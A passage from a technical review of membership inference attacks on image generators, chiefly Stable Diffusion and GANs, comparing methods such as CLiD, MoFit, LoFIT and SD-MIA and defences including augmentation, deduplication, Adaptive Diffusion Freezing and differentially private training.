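Caption-based scores have a problem on LAION data because the non-members have machine-translated captions, which tend to describe their images less well. Cha and colleagues measured this with CLIP, a separate model that rates how well a text matches an image. The CLIP rating alone, without Stable Diffusion, separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.668. After they matched the two groups on this rating, its AUC was 0.503.

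Zhai and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.678 for CLiD on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their non-members also had translated captions, and although they removed captions with non-English characters, they did not match members and non-members on how well the captions fit the images. CLiD measures almost exactly this fit, which may explain much of its success regardless of membership.

LoFIT's result on the matched set is better evidence, but members and non-members may still differ in other ways. Its success on random splits of Flickr30k and COCO shows that it can detect membership. The signal is much smaller on LAION. Cha and colleagues calculated how far each prediction would have to move towards an alternative prediction to reach the lowest loss. The median distance for non-members was 5.5 times that for members on COCO, but only 1.4 times on LAION.

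### When the caption is missing

An artist has her own picture but usually not the caption a developer trained with. She can substitute a caption from an image-description model, but this weakens the attacks considerably. In Zhai and colleagues' test with 20 updates per image and random crops and flips, using a machine-written caption lowered CLiD's AUC from 0.961 to 0.833 and its TPR at 1% FPR from 67.5% to 19.8%.

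Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *No Caption, No Problem*, found that the wrong caption hurts members more than non-members. On a model fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures, machine-written captions raised the average loss of members from 0.0253 to 0.0300, while the average for non-members stayed at about 0.043. This removes much of the difference that CLiD relies on, but the rise is itself a sign of membership. Their attack, MoFit, makes the rise as large as possible:

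1. Change the candidate image until the model predicts a fixed draw of noise well under an empty caption.
2. Search for the caption embedding (the list of numbers that the network receives in place of words) that gives the lowest loss on the changed image.
3. Use that embedding with the original image, and subtract the loss under an empty caption from the loss under the embedding.

A high result suggests membership, because the embedding fits the changed image and is therefore wrong for the original. MoFit combines this result with a second score, such as the loss under an empty caption. The first two steps search using gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access.

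The table compares MoFit with CLiD on three fine-tuned models, giving the AUC with the TPR at 1% FPR in brackets.

| Attack | COCO | Flickr | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLiD, original caption | 0.903 (68.8%) | 0.951 (77.2%) | 0.992 (90.1%) |
| CLiD, machine-written caption | 0.865 (50.8%) | 0.852 (40.6%) | 0.834 (19.2%) |
| MoFit | 0.942 (47.0%) | 0.913 (53.2%) | 0.973 (50.5%) |

MoFit recovers most of the loss in AUC but less of the loss in TPR, and on COCO its TPR is slightly below that of CLiD with a machine-written caption. The COCO and Flickr models were trained for 150,000 updates, which made them easy to attack. MoFit takes seven to nine minutes per image on one graphics card. Stopping the first search early cut that step from about six minutes to 22 seconds and still gave an AUC of 0.90 on a sample of 200 COCO images.

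Jeon and colleagues also tested MoFit on the pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the members were 431 images that the model was already known to have memorised. Ordinary training images would be harder to detect than these, yet the AUC was only 0.710, below PFAMI's 0.782, although MoFit caught about twice as many members at 1% FPR.

LoFIT is an alternative that needs less computation. With machine-written captions on the lightly trained COCO model, its AUC was 0.763 when the attacker compared them only with the empty caption. Adding random noise to the embedding of the machine-written caption, instead of switching captions, raised the AUC to 0.904 with 64 queries. This variant needs no gradients, but the attacker must be able to feed an embedding directly to the network.

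*VidLeaks* (2026) reports that attacks on text-to-video models are stronger with captions generated by Google's Gemini than with the captions used in training. It attributes this to the original captions having too little detail to bring out what the model has memorised.

### Attacks that see only finished images

All these scores require at least the network's noise predictions. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attacks fine-tuned models using only their finished images, but the attacker must be able to choose both the prompt and the starting noise. The attacker also needs a copy of the pretrained model that the developer fine-tuned, or a close substitute. The open-source diffusers library lets users set the starting noise, but the attack would not work on a website that accepts only a prompt.

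The attack relies on a flaw in the usual noise schedules. At the last timestep, Stable Diffusion's training images still have a weight of about 0.068, so the network can learn to use what remains of an image. The attacker uses the pretrained model and DDIM's deterministic update to turn the candidate into almost pure noise, gives this noise and the caption to the fine-tuned model, and measures the distance from the generated image to the candidate. A small distance suggests membership.

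On COCO, the attack had an AUC of 0.905 and a TPR of 21.8% at 1% FPR. Starting from random noise instead lowered these to 0.622 and 7.0%. SecMI reached 0.894 on the same model, which suggests that it had trained for a long time, so the attack might do much worse on a lightly fine-tuned one. With machine-written captions, its AUC fell to 0.635. (On fine-tuned models, Pang and Wang had already reported an AUC of 0.95 for a black-box attack.)

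SD-MIA assumes the least access, since the attacker only submits prompts and receives images. Qi and colleagues argue that a model tends to produce much the same picture from a member's caption and from similar captions. In their attack, a language model rewrites the candidate's caption by changing its wording, style or some of its content. The attacker generates an image from each version and uses CLIP or a similar model to compare it with the candidate, along with machine-written descriptions of both. Averaging only the most similar results reduces the effect of generations that differ from the candidate by chance.

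Cha and colleagues reran SD-MIA on the matched LAION images and got an AUC of 0.571. At 5% FPR it identified 11.2% of members, slightly more than LoFIT, which needs far more access. But its AUC was only 0.502 to 0.519 on the three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Those models were trained on each member dozens of times, so a score that detects membership after one or two passes in pretraining should have worked better on them.

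The LAION result may therefore reflect differences between the images. Matching the groups by their CLIP ratings had lowered SD-MIA's AUC from 0.611 to 0.571. The score also separated the non-members that Cha and colleagues kept from those they discarded, with an AUC of 0.635, although Stable Diffusion had trained on neither.

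## Defences and what they cost

### Withholding the scores

The easiest defence is to withhold the attack scores. A GAN's developer can release the generator and delete the discriminator, which stops the strongest attack on most GANs. An attacker can still train a surrogate on the generator's samples, but such attacks did little better than guessing against GANs trained on 20,000 photographs. Deleting the discriminator therefore removes most of the known risk when the training set is that large.

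The network that generates a diffusion model's images also produces the denoising loss, so a developer can't remove the source of the attack score before releasing the model. Anyone who downloads the model can compute the plain loss, SecMI, PIA and DIME. A developer can withhold the noise predictions only by keeping the model on its own servers, as commercial services normally do. Attacks that use only finished images remain possible, although a service can block one of them by choosing the starting noise itself.

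Some defences for classifiers, such as rounding the confidences or returning only the top few labels, have no counterpart for generative models, which don't return confidences.

Withholding the weights does not change the model, so the attacks work just as well if the weights leak. It also denies access to artists and regulators who want to check what the developer trained on.

### Regularisation and augmentation

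Hayes and colleagues tested two ways of reducing overfitting in GANs trained on faces. Dropout randomly switches off each connection in the discriminator with a probability of one half during training. Weight normalisation separates the length of each weight vector from its direction. The table shows how many percentage points better than guessing the discriminator attack did when the training set was made up of the 10 or 500 people with the most photographs.

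| Defence | 10 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 52 |
| Weight normalisation | 88 | 46 |
| Dropout | 70 | 23 |

The largest possible gain over guessing differs between the two columns. The undefended attack was almost perfect at every training set size, so a gain of 52 points implies that guessing was right about 48% of the time. With dropout, the attack kept about four-fifths of the possible gain with 10 people and a little under half with 500.

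Dropout also slowed training, so the models needed more epochs to produce plausible faces. If the tests compared models after equal numbers of epochs, some of dropout's protection may reflect slower learning. Weight normalisation often made training unstable, with the generator or the discriminator outperforming the other.

For diffusion models, SecMI's developers compared several kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10. Two rows of their published table seem to have the attack success rate (ASR) and the AUC in each other's columns. Without augmentation, for instance, the table lists an ASR of 0.964 and an AUC of 0.912, which is impossible. Suppose a threshold catches a share t of members and flags a share f of non-members. Every pair of a caught member and an unflagged non-member is in the right order, so

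AUC ≥ t(1 − f) ≥ t − f = 2·ASR − 1

An ASR of 0.964 would need an AUC of at least 0.928. All four pairs of numbers in the rows for no augmentation and Cutout fail this check, and swapping the two numbers in each pair removes the contradiction. The table below gives the AUCs after the swap.

| Augmentation | SecMI, threshold | SecMI, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.972 |
| Random flips | 0.881 | 0.951 |
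| Cutout | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| RandAugment | 0.530 | not tested |

Of the augmentations that left the model usable, random flips gave the most protection. They are a default in diffusion training, so most "undefended" models in the literature already have this protection. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, made almost no difference to the threshold attack, and the classifier attack did better with it than without. RandAugment, which applies much stronger distortions, brought the attack close to random guessing, but training failed to converge and the generated images were badly distorted. With L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, the model produced only meaningless images.

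### Removing duplicates and stopping early

A developer can also reduce memorisation by removing extra copies of images from the training data. The researchers who ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 diffusion models removed near-duplicates, about a tenth of the images, and retrained the model. In about a million generated images, the number of training images reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986, or 23%. They expect a larger effect on datasets collected from the web. Most of the images they extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 copies in its training data, although they had chosen heavily duplicated images to search for.

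"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" did not measure how removing duplicates affects membership inference. Removing them should reduce leakage from images the model would otherwise have trained on many times, but it also removes the ambiguity that made duplicated images the hardest for LiRA.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that developers run the attack during training and stop training when the samples look good but the attack is still weak. This works only if there is a period when quality is already high and memorisation has barely begun. Their face models had almost no such period, but Bonnaire and colleagues' diffusion models did, and it lasted longer when there were more faces in the training set.

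The developer also has to monitor training with a strong attack, because caption-based scores can detect members while the plain loss still shows almost no gap between members and non-members. A less demanding check is to add canaries, which are images of random noise, to the training set and compare their losses after training with those of similar images left out. In a test on CIFAR-10, some canaries inserted only twice reached the highest exposure the test could measure.

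### Adaptive Diffusion Freezing

Most of these measures treat all timesteps alike, although membership shows much more at some timesteps than at others. Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, propose a defence that stops parts of the training set from contributing at certain timesteps. In its basic form it has five steps:

1. Divide the training images at random into ten subsets.
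2. Train normally for five passes and record each subset's denoising loss at each timestep.
3. Subtract the loss in the fifth pass from the loss in the first. Treat a large drop as a sign that the model is likely to memorise that subset at that timestep.
4. Convert the drops into probabilities and draw a fixed mask, which freezes three of the ten subsets at every timestep.
5. Run the main training, and ignore the loss of any image whose subset is frozen at the timestep drawn for it.

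The model therefore still trains on each image at about 70% of timesteps on average. The table compares the method with other defences on CIFAR-10. GSA is the white-box attack that uses gradients. A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) means better images.

| Defence | FID | SecMI AUC | GSA AUC | GSA TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 0.737 | 0.858 | 23.9% |
| Cutout | 29.1 | 0.665 | 0.635 | 2.1% |
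| L2 regularisation | 27.2 | 0.521 | 0.559 | 1.4% |
| Differentially private training | 22.1 | 0.563 | 0.745 | 9.1% |
| Distillation | 55.2 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 1.3% |
| Adaptive Diffusion Freezing | 17.7 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 3.4% |

Adaptive Diffusion Freezing was the only defence that did not make the images worse. L2 regularisation and distillation gave slightly more protection at a much higher cost in quality. (In distillation, a first model generates images, the developer discards those too close to real training images, and a second model trains only on the rest.)

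These results are probably near the favourable end of the range. Guo and colleagues chose a setting for each adjustable defence that kept its FID close to the undefended model's. When they repeated their own method with different random divisions of the data, SecMI's AUC was between 0.611 and 0.617, well above the 0.553 in the table. This suggests that the table used a stronger setting. The undefended model was also less exposed than many others. For comparison, SecMI's AUC was 0.881 on the CIFAR-10 model released with the attack, and good CIFAR-10 models have an FID of about 3.

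Guo and colleagues found that their mask protected members better than freezing the same share of timesteps at random for each image, with almost the same image quality. The reason is not obvious, because random subsets of 2,500 images should have nearly identical average losses and the method freezes the same number of subsets at every timestep, so the risk estimate gives little basis for choosing one subset over another. When they checked the risk estimate on individual images, the correlation between an image's drop in loss and the attack's confidence was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

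An attacker who knows the mask can concentrate on the timesteps that are not frozen. Doing so made GSA stronger, but still weaker than it was against the undefended model. On a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 3, the defence lowered GSA's AUC only from 0.682 to 0.653. Training took 2.4 times as long with the defence, and the method offers no guarantee against untested attacks.

### Differential privacy

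Differential privacy does offer such a guarantee, by limiting how much one training record can change the probability of any outcome. The usual version adds a small allowance δ to the earlier definition:

P(outcome with one training set) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome with the other) + δ

A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is often 0.00001.

Do and Alabi derive a limit on membership inference from this definition. Compare training with a record x and training without it. The attacker's answer, "member", depends on the trained model, so the definition applies to it as an outcome. Its probability is the TPR if x was in the training set and the FPR if it was not. Therefore

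TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The table gives the resulting limits on the TPR, leaving out δ.

| ε | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | no limit | no limit | 29.8% |
| 10 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 1 and a 1% FPR, the insurer from the first section, with 100 members among 10,000 scans, would flag at most three members along with 99 non-members. At the same FPR, the limit on the share of members flagged reaches 100% when ε is about 4.6, so at ε = 8 it does not constrain the attack.

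The limit holds for every kind of access, including white-box, and even for an attacker who knows all the other training records. But it applies to each record separately. If the training set contains five photographs of one person, the ε for all five together can be five times as large.

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes each training step:

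1. Compute the gradient separately for each image in the batch.
2. Clip it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the weights with the result.

Clipping limits how much one image can change the weights, and the noise hides a change of that size. The developer calculates ε from the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps. More noise lowers ε and more steps raise it, so the long training that diffusion models need weakens the privacy guarantee as well as taking a lot of computation.

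### Attacks on privately trained models

Hayes and colleagues tested a private GAN that adds noise inside the discriminator as it processes images. They trained it for 500 epochs on photographs of the ten people who appear most often in the dataset. The discriminator attack did no better than guessing at ε = 1.5 and reached 85% accuracy at ε = 28.3. Below ε = 10, the generated faces were very bad.

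Early attempts to train diffusion models with DP-SGD went worse. Training did not converge in the SecMI experiments. In the LiRA experiments on CIFAR-10 models, it failed to converge even at ε of about 50, and either clipping or noise alone was enough to make training fail.

By 2026, Do and Alabi could complete differentially private training on 1,000 celebrity photographs, with ε set to 1, 4 or 10. They put all of each person's photographs in either the member set or the non-member set, so that recognising a face would not help the attacks. Without differential privacy, the five attacks had AUCs from 0.754 to 0.869 and identified 10% to 22% of members at a 1% false positive rate. With it, the AUCs fell to between 0.481 and 0.529, and no attack identified more than 1.8% of members.

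The attacks did no better at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, although the theorem gives no useful limit at ε = 10. The theorem's limit covers the worst possible record and attacker, and real attacks can fall far short of it. But Do and Alabi report no measure of image quality for these private models. A network that had learned almost nothing would also resist every attack, so the result does not show that a useful model can be this private.

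All five attacks also used only the network's noise predictions. In tests by Guo and colleagues, DP-SGD limited SecMI to an AUC of 0.563, but GSA, which uses gradients, still reached 0.745. They do not state ε, but GSA identified 2.9% of members at 0.1% FPR. By the formula above, a TPR 29 times the FPR suggests an ε of at least 3.4. An auditor who tests a private model with the denoising loss alone could therefore miss a lot of leakage.

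### Image quality under differential privacy

Private training has improved a great deal since those failures. A technique called noise multiplicity averages an image's gradient over several draws of diffusion noise before the update. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that this causes no extra privacy loss. It takes more computation, though, and private training also needs more computation as images and models grow.

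*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) collects the FIDs of several private generators. The table gives those at ε = 10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DP-DM | 97.7 | 78.3 |
| DP-MEPF | 29.1 | 17.4 |
| DP-Promise | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| DP-Diffusion | 9.8 | not listed |
| DP-LDM | 8.4 | 14.3 |

The best CIFAR-10 FID at ε = 10 is still nearly three times the FID of about 3 that ordinary diffusion models reach. Another method, DP-API, avoids private training by steering a public image generator towards the private data. It has an FID of 7.87 at ε = 0.67, where the theorem limits an attacker to identifying about 2% of members at 1% FPR.

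*From Easy to Hard++* (2026) isolates the effect of the noise more directly by training the same system, FETA-Pro, with and without it on four datasets. At ε = 10, the noise raised the FID from 1.1 to 2.5 on one dataset and from 6.6 to 20.3 on another. Yet classification accuracy, the paper's measure of how useful the synthetic images are, fell by only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. A hospital training a classifier on synthetic scans may therefore accept the noise more readily than a company selling pictures.

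Small training sets, which leak most, are also the hardest to train on privately. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026), DP-SGD lowered a diffusion model's structural similarity score on handwritten digits from 0.53 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. *DPImageBench* (2025), which compares private methods under the same conditions, finds that they still struggle with high-resolution images.

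LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small set of added weights, can balance privacy and quality better than fine-tuning the whole model. But *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) reports that even with LoRA, the FID under DP-SGD rose substantially as ε fell below about 16. The paper instead adds noise once, to a short numerical summary of the private images, and a second network turns the summary into the LoRA weights. With this method, quality stayed nearly the same down to an ε of about 1. The second network first had to train on 30,000 public CIFAR-10 images, so a developer needs plenty of public data similar to the private data.

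DP-LDM and DP-Diffusion also start from models pretrained on public images. Their privacy guarantee covers only the private images used in later training, so it doesn't protect an artist whose drawings were in the public collection.
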